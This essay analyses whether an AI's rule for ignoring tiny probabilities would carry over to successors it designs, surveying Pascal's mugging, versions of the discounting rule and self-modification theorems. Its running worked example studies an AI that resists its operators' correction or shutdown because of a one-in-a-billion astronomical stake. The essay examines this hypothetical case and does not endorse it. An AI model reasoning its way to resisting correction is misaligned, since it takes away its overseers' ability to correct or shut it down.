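# Whether AI-designed successors would inherit a rule for ignoring tiny probabilities

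## Ignoring tiny probabilities and building successors: the background

Small-probability discounting is a rule for making decisions under uncertainty that gives no weight to any possibility whose probability is below a threshold, t. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about the rule since the early eighteenth century, mostly as advice for people who face strange gambles. It could also be used in designing artificial intelligence, to stop a tiny chance of an enormous payoff from determining what a system does. But an AI may be able to build another AI or rewrite itself, and the resulting system need not follow the same rule.

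### Expected utility and long odds

The rule departs from the standard theory of rational choice, on which an agent maximises expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. To find the expected utility of an option X, the agent multiplies the utility u(o) of each possible outcome o by its probability p(o), and adds up the results:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

Suppose one option gives four happy days for certain, and another gives a 1-in-10 chance of fifty happy days and otherwise nothing. The first is worth 4, and the second is worth 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0 = 5. An expected-utility maximiser always picks the option with the largest sum, so it takes the gamble.

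Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, sets out the two usual defences of maximising expected utility. One is that over a long run of gambles the average gain is very likely to come close to the expected utility. The other is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Kosonen illustrates a gap in the long-run defence with a story in which Satan offers humanity a coin toss every fifty years, with fifty years of torture for everyone on tails and unimaginable bliss on heads. There will be some 20 million tosses before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, and the chance that heads ever comes up is one in a googolplex. If the bliss is large enough, a maximiser accepts every time, and the almost certain long-run result is a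 billion years of torture.

This willingness is called fanaticism. An agent is fanatical if, for any probability p above zero and any modest good u, there is some payoff U so large that the agent prefers a chance p of U to u for certain. A maximiser whose utilities have no upper limit is fanatical, because it prefers the gamble whenever U is greater than u/p. If p is one in a billion and u is 4 happy days, a payoff of slightly more than four billion happy days is enough.

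Fanaticism is hard to avoid, even though it seems like a mistake, because a series of trades that each look good can lead to it. Kosonen uses an example from Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. The devil offers someone with one year to live a 0.999 probability of ten years of happy life instead. The next offer is a hundred years with probability 0.999², which looks better still. After 50,000 such trades, the person has a chance of about 2 in 10^22 of getting 10^50,000 years of happy life. Anyone who rejects this outcome must either refuse some trade that multiplies the prize by ten and its probability by 0.999, or deny that a series of improvements is an improvement overall.

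The best-known case against fanaticism is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky (2007) named in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. With two arrows, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987; with three, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes; with four, the number is far larger still. Yudkowsky's worry is that such an enormous number takes only a few symbols to describe. Under the formal versions of Occam's razor that interested Yudkowsky, each extra bit in the shortest program for a hypothesis halves its probability. Raising the number of victims from a million to 3^^^^3 adds few bits, so it reduces the threat's probability by far less than it increases the stake.

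*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) gives the story specific numbers. Pascal has ten livres in his wallet, worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days in exchange for the wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^-16). The expected gain is 10^18 × 10^-16 = 100 days, minus the one day he gives up, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Every quantity in the story is finite, so he cannot reject the deal by appealing to the problems with infinity that affect his original wager on God.

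Kosonen reports two versions of the suggestion that Pascal should become more doubtful as the mugger's promises grow. Peter Baumann held that the probability should fall faster than the promised utility rises. Robin Hanson held that when a great many people exist, they cannot all control one another's fate, so the credence should shrink in proportion to their number. Kosonen replies to Hanson that the mugger can instead promise to lengthen Pascal's own life, which doesn't require a large number of people. Baumann's proposal would work if it were true, but it requires probabilities to fall fast enough to offset any payoff anyone can name, and under the razor Yudkowsky describes they do not.

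### A one-in-a-billion reason to resist correction

A person would dismiss the mugger's offer. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that actually calculated probabilities and utilities, because it would have no way to second-guess its own code, and a philosopher could take control of it with an offer made as a joke. Razdan's *Bounding the Long Tail* treats this as a problem of agent design and proposes a cutoff for negligible probabilities to protect against such offers. But an AI could have the same problem without a mugger if it took an unlikely theory seriously.

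Take an AI whose operators want to correct it, that is, to change its goals, retrain it or switch it off. The figures that follow are invented. On everything the AI ordinarily believes, accepting correction is better than resisting by 1,000 units of utility. It also gives a credence of one in a billion (10^-9) to some view on which accepting correction would be astronomically bad, worse than resisting by 10^15 units. The expected advantage of accepting is then

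(1 − 10^-9) × 1,000 − 10^-9 × 10^15 ≈ 1,000 − 1,000,000 = −999,000

and the AI resists. The AI is all but certain that it ought to accept, and the certainty makes no difference. Any stake above about 10^12 would have had the same effect.

If the AI has a threshold t of one in a million, it ignores the strange view, whose probability is a thousand times smaller, and treats the remaining possibilities as if they were the only ones. The second term drops out of the sum, leaving 1,000, so the AI accepts correction. Raising the stake to 10^30 or to 3^^^^3 doesn't change this, because the AI compares the probability with t before considering the stake.

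An equally unlikely view might make resistance astronomically bad and cancel the case against accepting, but the cancelling would have to be almost exact. If the AI's credence in the opposite view is 0.9 in a billion, with the same stake, the difference is 10^-10 × 10^15 = 100,000 units against accepting, still a hundred times the ordinary considerations. Yudkowsky pointed out, in discussing the mugger, that unless the probabilities cancel precisely, the leftover differences determine the decision.

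The rule prevents the AI from acting on the strange view only if the AI's credence in that view is below the threshold. If the threshold is one in a million and the credence is one in a thousand, the AI still counts the view and resists. The rule also removes improbable reasons not to resist, including a one-in-a-billion chance that the AI is itself dangerous and needs correcting. The example also assumes that the AI decides by multiplying probabilities by values and adding the results, which a trained neural network might not do.

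### Where to put the threshold

Nicolaus Bernoulli, a mathematician in Basel, proposed the rule in a letter of 20 February 1714, which Richard Pulskamp translated in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). Considering a game he had devised, Bernoulli concluded that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they promise. In Gabriel Cramer's later, simpler version of the game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the player receives 1 coin if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third and so on. Each toss adds half a coin to the expected payout (½ × 1, ¼ × 2, ⅛ × 4), so the total is infinite, but Cramer remarked that no sensible person would pay 20 coins to play.

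Cramer preferred a different solution. In 1728 he suggested that beyond some 16 million coins, more money brings no more pleasure, which cuts the value of the game to 13 coins. This was an early version of the main rival to small-probability discounting, a ceiling on utility. A ceiling stops fanaticism, but it creates problems when the utilities stand for lives instead of coins. Kosonen notes that with a ceiling, saving some very large number of people for certain is better than saving any number, however large, with a probability just below one.

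Bernoulli replied to Cramer that people refuse the game because they regard the loss as practically certain, whatever they think about the use of a fortune. He then tried to infer a threshold from their behaviour. He reasoned that if nobody will pay 20 coins, people must be treating a win of 32 coins or more as impossible. The chance of such a win is 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/32, so they count a probability of 1/32 as nothing. This also excludes the 16-coin prize, whose probability is exactly 1/32, and makes the game worth 2 coins. In a letter of 1732 he kept that prize and got 2½. He told Cramer that the threshold was impossible to fix, and that there was no more reason to count a probability of 1/100 as null than one of 1/99.

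The naturalist Buffon, whose 1777 essay appears in English in Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010), *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, set a threshold by looking for a danger that reasonable people ignore. His mortality tables put the odds that a man of 56 would live out the day at 10,189 to 1. Buffon reasoned that men of that age don't worry about dying before tomorrow, even though death is what people fear most, so he treated any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less as zero. He applied this to hopes as well as fears. He would have offered an even bet that a man who bought a ticket every day in a lottery with one prize and ten thousand blanks would die before he won. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, liked the method but objected that the tables include people who are already ill and do worry. He thought 1 in 100,000 was a better threshold.

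Condorcet's threshold for ignoring a probability was 1 in 144,768. Kosonen reports that this was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old man's, a difference nobody worries about. The most recent threshold is far smaller. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that maximisers will in some situations needlessly end up, with high probability, poor and close to death, so very small probabilities should count as zero whatever the utilities. Kosonen puts Monton's threshold between 1/2^50 and 1/2^51, or about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because Monton treats the chance of at least fifty tails in a row as negligible. Monton considers the choice of threshold subjective within reason.

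The AI that faces correction would ignore the one-in-a-billion view and accept correction under Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, but it would resist under Monton's, because one in a billion is about two million times his threshold. Monton's threshold does let Pascal refuse to pay Bostrom's mugger, but only narrowly. Pascal's credence is 1 in 10 quadrillion, and at 1 in a quadrillion he would still have had to pay.

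A high threshold has its own drawback, which is that it excludes some risks people seem right to take seriously. The forum essay *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* collects examples with probabilities near one in a million. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, so the chance of a failure on a typical flight is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Pilots still train for it, though an airline that followed Buffon's principle could skip the training. Astronomers watch for asteroids even though the chance of a planet-killing collision is perhaps one in a million to one in ten million per century.

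The same essay raises the difficulty of whether to apply the rule to single acts or to a series of them. It roughly estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million, which Buffon would have ignored. Someone who did it every day for fifty years would run a risk of about 14 per cent. The rule would therefore ignore the danger if applied to each crossing, but not if applied to the whole habit, and formal versions of the rule differ on which to assess.

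Kosonen, following Beckstead and Thomas, adds that no threshold excludes all the objectionable gambles and only those. Probabilities just above the threshold still lead to fanaticism. For example, an AI that ignores probabilities below one in a million will still prefer a two-in-a-million chance of 10^15 units to a certain gain of 1,000. A vague threshold makes the cutoff less abrupt but does not remove the problem.

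A forum post of October 2025, *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, describes an argument from background uncertainty that may give a less arbitrary threshold for ignoring tiny probabilities. An agent is usually unsure how much value the world will contain regardless of what it does. If that uncertainty is spread widely enough, the slight improvement from a long shot can become negligible by comparison. The long shot is then less likely than the safe option to reach some levels of value, and the agent may reasonably pass it up. On this approach, the threshold depends on the shape of the agent's uncertainty, so two agents with different uncertainties could have different thresholds.

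### Successors and self-modification

An AI's builders choose a threshold for that one system, but the system may later design another AI or change its own code. The resulting AI is a successor, and the AI that designed it is the parent.

An AI that rewrites itself faces the same kind of decision as one that builds a successor, because rewriting oneself amounts to building a successor and retiring in its favour. In both cases the parent compares possible designs, predicts what each would lead to, and picks one by the rule it follows at the time. A parent that goes on running can watch over its successor and perhaps repair it, which may change its predictions but not the form of the choice. An AI that ignores possibilities with probability below t also ignores them when it judges designs, so small-probability discounting affects whether the successor inherits that rule.

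An agent is reflectively consistent if it is willing to build a successor that decides the same way it does, and reflectively stable if it is willing to build only such successors. A satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected utility meets a set threshold, is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. It would approve another satisficer, but also a maximiser that it expected to meet the threshold. Some agents are not even reflectively consistent and would approve only a successor that decides differently.

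Both terms apply to one feature of an AI at a time. An AI that values only paperclips will ordinarily build only successors that value only paperclips, because any other kind would make fewer paperclips, so its goal is reflectively stable. Its way of handling small probabilities may not be. The AI could pass on its goal perfectly but change the threshold for ignoring small probabilities, if it expected the change to serve the goal.

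Researchers call it "tiling" when a property persists down a whole line of agents because none of them wants to change it. Most work on tiling is about how a parent agent could justify trusting its successor, and a parent that relies on formal proof runs into a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle. For a rule about small probabilities, the first question is whether the parent would want to pass it on.

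Four things can happen to the rule when a parent AI builds a successor. The parent may copy the rule with the threshold unchanged. It may drop the rule on purpose and build an expected-utility maximiser, or something else that gives weight to every possibility. It may keep the rule but set a new threshold to suit the successor's situation. Or it may lose the rule without deciding against it, by leaving it out of the design or failing to reproduce it correctly.

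## Different versions of the rule and what a copy would have to contain

A parent AI could not pass on small-probability discounting just by writing "ignore tiny probabilities" into its successor's design, because the instruction doesn't specify what the probabilities are probabilities of. Agents that settle this differently will choose differently in simple bets. Even Monton, who defends the rule, admits to having no complete decision theory. Kosonen checks the main versions of the rule against principles that most decision theorists accept. The most basic is statewise dominance, which requires an agent to prefer one option to another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better.

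### Ignoring unlikely outcomes

The simplest version is naive discounting. The agent deletes every outcome whose probability is below t, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then maximises expected utility. Suppose one option pays $1,000,000 in a state with probability below t and nothing otherwise, while another always pays nothing. A naive discounter deletes the $1,000,000 outcome and is indifferent between the two options, which violates statewise dominance.

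Lexical discounting adds a tie-breaker. The agent first compares options by their discounted expected utilities and, if these are equal, compares their ordinary expected utilities, which count every possibility. The agent therefore takes the free chance of a million dollars. But Kosonen shows that lexical discounting violates dominance in other cases. In the following case, a dollar is worth one unit of utility and the threshold is 0.03, which is far too high to be realistic but makes the arithmetic easy.

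| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The options differ only in state 2, where B pays $90 more. A gives a 0.5 chance of $10 and a 0.01 chance of $100. Deleting the $100 outcome leaves 0.99 of the probability, so A is worth (0.5 / 0.99) × 10 ≈ 5.05. B gives a 0.49 chance of $10 and a 0.02 chance of $100, which is still below the threshold, so B is worth (0.49 / 0.98) × 10 = 5. The values differ, so the tie-breaker doesn't apply and the agent picks A. The larger prize in state 2 lowers B's value because it moves one per cent of the probability from an outcome the agent counts to one it deletes.

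### How finely to divide the outcomes

Both versions depend on what counts as a single outcome. An AI might be certain that its operators will switch it off during the coming year but not know when. If it treats shutdown at each of the year's roughly 31.5 million seconds as a separate, equally likely outcome, each has a probability of about 3 in 100 million. With a threshold of one in a million, the AI ignores all of them. An agent that describes outcomes in enough detail finds them all negligible, which Kosonen calls the outcome individuation problem.

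An obvious remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. Someone who doesn't care whether they get a dollar or an apple would then add the two probabilities together. Likewise, an AI that doesn't care exactly which second it is shut down would add up the probabilities for each second. The remedy fails if the AI cares even slightly, perhaps because each extra second of running is worth a little to it. The AI could lower its threshold whenever the probability of every outcome falls below it, but even that doesn't always work. In Kosonen's extreme case, an ideally sharp dart is thrown at a board on which every point has a different value. Each point has probability zero, so every outcome falls below any threshold above zero.

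*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) considers self-adjusting thresholds, such as one that excludes any outcome at least n times less likely than the most likely one. An agent using such a threshold always has at least one outcome to consider, but it still reacts too strongly when a small difference splits one likely outcome into many unlikely ones.

A successor could have the same written rule and threshold as its parent and still ignore a danger its parent took seriously. No source draws this conclusion, but it follows from the definitions. Suppose a parent with a threshold of one in a million treats "retraining goes wrong" as one outcome with a probability of 3 in a million. It takes the danger into account. Its successor understands training better and distinguishes ten ways for retraining to go wrong, each slightly better or worse than the others and each with a probability of 0.3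 in a million. The successor ignores all ten because each is below the threshold, even though the total probability of failure is still 3 in a million.

Some versions of the rule depend on the agent's information. Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, replaces the probability threshold with a threshold of abnormality, meaning how much explanation an event would need given the agent's evidence. If an agent knows only that building materials usually release little of the radioactive gas radon, a high level would not need special explanation, and the agent should consider the danger. If thorough tests have cleared the materials, a high level would need explaining, and the agent may ignore it. A successor with different test results could therefore follow the same rule and ignore different risks. Smith also makes ignoring such risks optional, so an agent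 may use ordinary expected utility instead. A successor that always used ordinary expected utility would comply with the theory but lack the protection the rule was meant to give.

*An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argues for a related rule in which the agent rounds down probabilities when forming beliefs rather than when making decisions, because evidence is usually too coarse to fix a definite probability for a very improbable outcome. If so, a successor with more precise evidence might have no grounds to round where its parent did.

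### Ignoring unlikely states

State discounting deletes improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes, and it keeps the tie-breaker. In the $10/$100 case, it deletes states 2 and 3 for both options. The options are identical in what remains, so they tie at 5. The tie-breaker then correctly picks B, whose ordinary expected utility is 6.9, compared with 6 for A.

An agent can also divide states too finely. Kosonen's remedy is to merge states if each option being compared has the same result in all of them. But the division then depends on which options the agent is comparing. Under pairwise state discounting, the agent compares options two at a time and divides the states again for each pair. Kosonen's example uses a random number from 1 to 100 and a threshold of 0.02. Option A pays $1,000 on 1 or 2 and otherwise nothing. Option B always pays $10. Option C pays $1,000 on 1 and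 otherwise $1.

| Comparison | States after merging | States ignored | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1–2 (0.02); 3–100 (0.98) | none | A, by 20 to 10 |
| B and C | 1 (0.01); 2–100 (0.99) | 1 | B, by 10 to 1 |
| C and A | 1 (0.01); 2 (0.01); 3–100 (0.98) | 1 and 2 | C, by 1 to 0 |

The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so when all three are available, none of them is best. An expected-utility maximiser would choose A, which has an expected utility of 20, compared with 10.99 for C and 10 for B.

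Set-dependent state discounting avoids this by dividing the states once for the whole set of options. With all three available, the agent ignores the numbers 1 and 2 in every comparison and ranks B first, C second and A last. But removing C, which the agent would never have chosen, makes it merge 1 and 2 again, count the $1,000, and switch from B to A. A more capable successor will probably think of options that its parent would have missed. Under this version (again an inference), each new option can divide the states further and push more of them below the threshold.

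Both these versions also violate stochastic dominance, which requires an agent to prefer one option to another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Kosonen replaces the four states of the $10/$100 case with two separate coins, one for each option, that occasionally land on edge. Every prize and its probability stay the same. The agent now ignores any state in which either coin lands on edge, so it values A at 5.05 and B at 5 and prefers A, although it preferred B when a single device determined both results.

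A third way to divide states is to compare each option separately with a fixed baseline, usually what would happen if the agent did nothing. The division then doesn't depend on the menu, but the original error returns. In the $10/$100 case, the agent compares each option with getting nothing. It counts state 2 when it evaluates A, because A pays $10 in both states, but ignores state 2 when it evaluates B. The values are again 5.05 for A and 5 for B, so the agent prefers A, the dominated option.

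### Cutting off the extremes

The versions Kosonen considers most plausible ignore the extremes of an option's results. Under stochastic discounting, the agent finds the largest gain it has at least probability t of equalling or exceeding, and treats any larger gain as equal to it. It limits losses in the same way. In the $10/$100 case, both options have a 0.51 chance of at least $10, and neither has a 0.03 chance of $100. The agent therefore treats the $100 prizes as $10 prizes, values each option at 0.51 × 10 = 5.1, and uses the tie-breaker to choose B.

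Tail discounting ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best, removes a total probability of t from each end, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. For A, this removes 0.03 from the chance of nothing, the whole 0.01 chance of $100, and 0.02 from the chance of $10. A is then worth (0.48 / 0.94) × 10 ≈ 5.1. B is worth the same, and the tie-breaker again picks B.

Both versions add up probabilities along a scale of value, so splitting one outcome into many equally good ones changes nothing. Tarsney counts this as a significant advantage of tail discounting. The ten kinds of retraining failure would be grouped together at the bottom of the scale, with a total probability of 3 in a million, and the successor would still count part of that danger.

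But even tail discounting can give a different result under a more detailed model if the newly distinguished outcomes differ enough in value. In an invented example, a parent assigns an accident, the worst outcome it considers, a probability of 2 in a million and a loss of 250 million units. With a threshold of one in a million, tail discounting removes half the probability and leaves an expected loss of about 250 units. The successor splits the accident into a minor form (probability 1.5 in a million, loss of 100 units) and a disastrous form (0.5 in a million, a billion units). The average loss from an accident is still about 250 million units, but tail discounting now removes all of the disastrous form and part of the minor one, so the expected loss falls to a ten-thousandth of a unit.

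Stochastic discounting also comes in two forms, which measure value from different starting points. Kosonen compares $1 for certain with a gamble that loses $1,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise wins $10, using a threshold of 0.02. An agent that considers gains and losses relative to its current position ignores the loss and gambles. An agent that considers its final wealth also gambles if it starts with nothing. But if it starts with $2,000, it is certain to end up with at least $1,000 even if it gambles, so it counts the loss and takes the dollar. For an altruistic agent, final value might include the value of the past. Such an agent could begin to count a remote danger merely because it learned that history had gone better than it thought.

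Stochastic and tail discounting avoid the dominance violations but break the axiom of independence, which says that mixing two options with the same third option should not reverse their order. Either kind of discounter would rather get $0 than take a coin toss in which it wins $1 or loses $1,000,000. If the agent instead gets $1 with probability 0.98, and otherwise gets either the toss or $0, the toss brings only a 0.01 chance of the loss. A stochastic discounter with a threshold of 0.02 ignores that chance and prefers the option with the toss. This exposes it to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off for certain.

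### Cibinel's dilemma

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (named after Nicolaus Bernoulli), argues that the difficulties are general. Some lotteries contain only improbable outcomes, none of which it seems right to ignore, so anyone who ignores tiny probabilities needs a procedure for deciding which outcomes to ignore. According to Cibinel, any such procedure either gives verdicts as fanatical as a maximiser's or produces cyclic preferences. Cibinel adds that letting the threshold vary with context leads to one of the same two problems.

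An example in Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) shows how tail discounting works and how background uncertainty can change its result. A donor can save 1,000 lives for certain through an anti-malaria charity, or fund research with a 10^-18 probability of producing 10^27 happy lives. The research has an expected value of a billion lives, but tail discounting with an ordinary threshold ignores so small a probability, so the donor picks the charity. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that 10^27 happy lives will exist whatever the donor does, funding the research brings the probability of an outcome that good to just over 0.01, which is too high to belong to the tail. The extra 10^-18 then counts in full, and the donor funds the research.

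The AI that faces correction could go wrong in the same way, though no source applies the argument to it. It accepted correction because the one-in-a-billion chance that doing so would lead to an astronomical loss fell below its threshold. Suppose it also sees a 1 per cent chance of an equally bad outcome from an unrelated cause. Accepting correction then adds one in a billion to a risk that the AI already counts, so it gives the addition full weight and resists correction, even though its rule and threshold have not changed.

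An agent can escape this by discounting the differences that its options make. It subtracts the baseline, here whatever would happen regardless of its choice, and applies tail discounting to the remaining gains and losses. The unrelated 1 per cent chance then no longer affects the choice, so the donor returns to the charity and the AI accepts correction. Barrett favours this version, difference-making discounting, but acknowledges that it leads to cycles. Suppose an agent ignores a 5 per cent chance, counts a 10 per cent one, and has $1,000,000 for certain. It pays a small fee to swap this for $50 plus a 95 per cent chance of the million, because it ignores the 5 per cent chance of losing it. For the same reason, it pays to swap again for $100 plus a 90 per cent chance. But it counts the 10 per cent difference between this and the original certain million, so it pays a third fee to return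 to where it started. A smaller threshold would not prevent this if the prize were proportionally larger.

Tarsney proves a more general result about any agent that always prefers some sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability, however large the stakes and whatever the background chances. Such an agent must have cyclic preferences if every outcome could be better and the agent prefers a better outcome for certain to a worse one for certain. One illustration of the proof uses 100 equally likely states and an agent that ignores differences of 1 per cent. The agent begins with 101 units in every state. It accepts a first trade that cuts one state to 1 unit and adds one unit in the other 99. It then accepts a second trade that cuts another state to 2 units and adds one unit everywhere else. After 100 such trades, the agent has 100 units in every state, one fewer than it started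 with. Tarsney notes that such cycles may be very long, since an agent that ignores differences smaller than 10^-15 need not have any cycle shorter than 10^15 steps.

Barrett replies to the dilemma that fanatics do no better. An agent with unlimited utilities values a ticket for the St. Petersburg game more than any finite sum. It will pay a little to exchange the ticket for one in a separate game whose prizes are all a dollar higher. Once it learns the finite amount the new ticket has won, it will pay any finite price to get the old ticket back. Barrett concludes that cycles and money pumps give no reason to prefer fanaticism. This is a good defence of discounting against fanaticism, but a parent that already discounts must still decide which procedure to write into its successor. The choice between tail and difference-making discounting determines whether the AI in the example resists correction.

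Tarsney suggests that an agent could have incomplete preferences and let its past choices settle them. In the 100-trade case, the agent begins with no preference between most of the positions, and each trade it accepts commits it to ranking the new position at least as high as the old one. After 99 trades, these commitments rule out the hundredth. This works only if the agent remembers its trades. A successor that inherited the policy without the record would have no such commitments and could accept the hundredth trade. If that inference is right, a copy of this version would have to include some of the parent's history.

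### One decision or a whole policy

Tarsney's sequence also shows that small risks add up, a problem for discounting that Lundgren and Stefánsson had raised in 2020. Under single-decision discounting, the agent applies the threshold to each choice separately, while under whole-policy discounting it applies the threshold once, to the overall results of a plan for all its future decisions. Stuart Armstrong's 2015 agent design uses whole-policy discounting.

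Single-decision discounting lets someone who crosses a road every day without looking ignore the danger, while whole-policy discounting requires them to count it. Kosonen reports that Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith answer such objections by saying that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. The agent then needs a way to tell which choices are relevantly similar, and a successor that grouped them differently would be following a different rule.

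The same question arises about how to group people. In another of Kosonen's cases, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. The bullet has a negligible chance of hitting any particular person but a high chance of hitting someone. An agent that applied the threshold to each person separately would approve of the shot for the sake of a few seconds' excitement.

Whole-policy discounting is not always the safer choice. Suppose an AI expects 2,000 requests for correction and sees, for each one, an independent one-in-a-billion chance that accepting would cause a loss of 10^15 units. Each chance is far below a threshold of one in a million. Over the whole plan, however, the probability of at least one such loss is about two in a million, so the AI counts it and plans to resist. If the worry is instead the same strange theory every time, and that theory is either true for all the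 requests or false for all of them, the probability stays at one in a billion and the AI accepts every correction. This example is also derived from the definitions. An AI with whole-policy discounting must therefore judge correctly which of its remote worries are independent of one another.

### What a faithful copy must fix

To decide as its parent does, a successor would need a design that settles at least these points:

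- The threshold, including what happens exactly at it. In the random-number case, an agent that ignored probabilities of 0.02 as well as those below 0.02 would prefer B to A, and the cycle would disappear. Barrett recommends a vague threshold, since there may be no exact point at which a probability becomes negligible, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. A copy would then have to reproduce the way the parent's program represents that vagueness.

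- The way outcomes are divided. If the division follows the agent's preferences, or the detail of its model, the same words will produce a different division in a successor with other preferences or a better model. The parent would have to fix its own categories in the design, or use a version that depends on them less, such as tail discounting.

- The baseline. A design might define it as the present state of the world, but each successor begins in a world that its parent has already changed. In Barrett's case, an agent that always measured from the original million would refuse to let its chance of keeping it fall to 90 per cent. A line of agents that each measured from its own starting point could give up the million 5 per cent at a time.

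- The treatment of ties. Without a tie-breaker, a successor would be indifferent to a free but very small chance of a million dollars. With one, the possibilities it normally ignores decide between options that are otherwise equal, and these options may include designs for its own successor.

- Whether the threshold covers single decisions or whole policies. If it covers policies, the design must also say whether the parent's policy includes its successors' choices. A thousand successors that each began a new policy, and each ignored an independent risk of just under one in a million, would together run a risk of about one in a thousand.

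## The case that the rule will be inherited unchanged

Even if a parent AI can specify all of these points in its successor's design, it must also prefer a successor that follows the rule, and it compares possible designs using the rule it already has. A parent that ignores tiny probabilities can foresee what a fanatical successor would sacrifice to pursue long shots, but it gives no weight to the possible gains. This is the main reason to expect it to copy the rule unchanged.

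### The parent's stake in keeping the rule

The argument adapts an older one about goals. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification, as an AI that values only paperclips would. A rule for ignoring tiny probabilities is part of how an AI makes decisions rather than one of its goals, but changing the rule in a successor would also change what the successor does, and the parent AI can judge those actions in advance.

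Take a parent with a threshold of one in a million that is choosing between a copy of itself and an expected-utility maximiser with the same goals. The figures are again invented. The parent sees a 1 per cent chance that someone will offer its successor a bad gamble, which costs 5 units and has a one-in-a-billion chance of paying 10^15. The copy would refuse. The maximiser would accept, because the gamble pays a million units on average. The parent compares building the maximiser with building the copy:

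| What happens | Probability | Difference in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody offers the gamble | 0.99 | 0 |
| The maximiser pays and wins nothing | just under 0.01 | −5 |
| The maximiser pays and wins | 10^-11 | about +10^15 |

The win is 100,000 times less likely than the threshold, so the parent ignores it. That leaves an expected loss of 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 units, so the parent builds the copy. A larger prize would make no difference. The parent counts the loss only because the offer's 1 per cent chance is far above the threshold. If the offer itself were too improbable, the parent would ignore the loss as well.

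A loss of 0.05 units is small, but the parent counts no benefit that would offset it, and the loss could easily be larger. Stuart Armstrong commented on the 2015 post *Anti-Pascaline agent* that an agent known to fall for Pascal's mugging attracts people who will try it. If a fanatical successor had a 50 per cent chance of receiving the offer, the expected loss would be 2.5 units. With the earlier figures for correction, a maximising successor would resist its operators because of the one-in-a-billion risk. If the operators were certain to try to correct it, the parent would count this as a loss of 1,000 units.

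The same reasoning can also lead an AI to keep the exact threshold. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that an AI would always gain by building a version of itself with half the threshold, handing over its resources and shutting down. The reply was that the new version would take risks the original would not. For example, if the original ignores chances below one in a million, a successor with half that threshold would give up 5 units for a 0.75-in-a-million chance of a vast prize. The original would ignore that chance and count only the loss of 5 units.

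The argument holds whether or not the rule is correct, because each kind of agent would favour a successor of its own kind. A maximiser in the parent's position would value the maximiser design at 0.01 × (1,000,000 − 5) = 9,999.95 units more than the discounting one, so it would build another maximiser. One drawback is that a discounter would also tend to preserve a threshold its builders had chosen badly.

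### What the parent must be able to foresee

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem and found that it depends on how the agent evaluates its future. They compared three kinds of agent. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. A chess-playing agent of this kind would rewrite its utility function to give every position the maximum score if it found a way to do so. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but assumes that changing its code won't change how it acts, so it is indifferent to rewriting itself and may do itself serious damage.

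A "realistic" agent predicts how a rewritten version of itself would act and judges those actions by its present utility function. The chess player foresees that changing its utility function would make it lose more games, so it leaves the function alone. Everitt and colleagues proved that such an agent makes only harmless changes to itself, meaning that its later versions still choose actions that are optimal by the original utility function.

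The parent in the example is realistic in this sense, because it predicts that the maximiser will accept the gamble and then applies its own threshold to the result. An ignorant discounter would expect the maximiser to refuse, so it would see no difference between the designs. But the theorem covers ordinary expected utility, so it doesn't prove that a discounter would preserve its rule.

Many systems also fail to meet its conditions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that reinforcement learners without a model of the world do not evaluate future scenarios by their current utility function, and that Q-learning, a common method, does not predict how self-modification will affect later behaviour. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) includes simulations in which an agent with a realistic design fails to preserve its reward function. For systems based on large language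 models, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) leaves open whether such guarantees persist when the systems repeatedly revise how they improve themselves.

### Armstrong's design

Armstrong's post examines whether the design of an agent that discounts small probabilities is stable. The agent resembles one that follows updateless decision theory, under which an agent does whatever it would have committed itself to before learning which situation it was in. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates the theory with a problem called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45. An updateless agent therefore pays on heads, even though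 by then paying can only lose it money.

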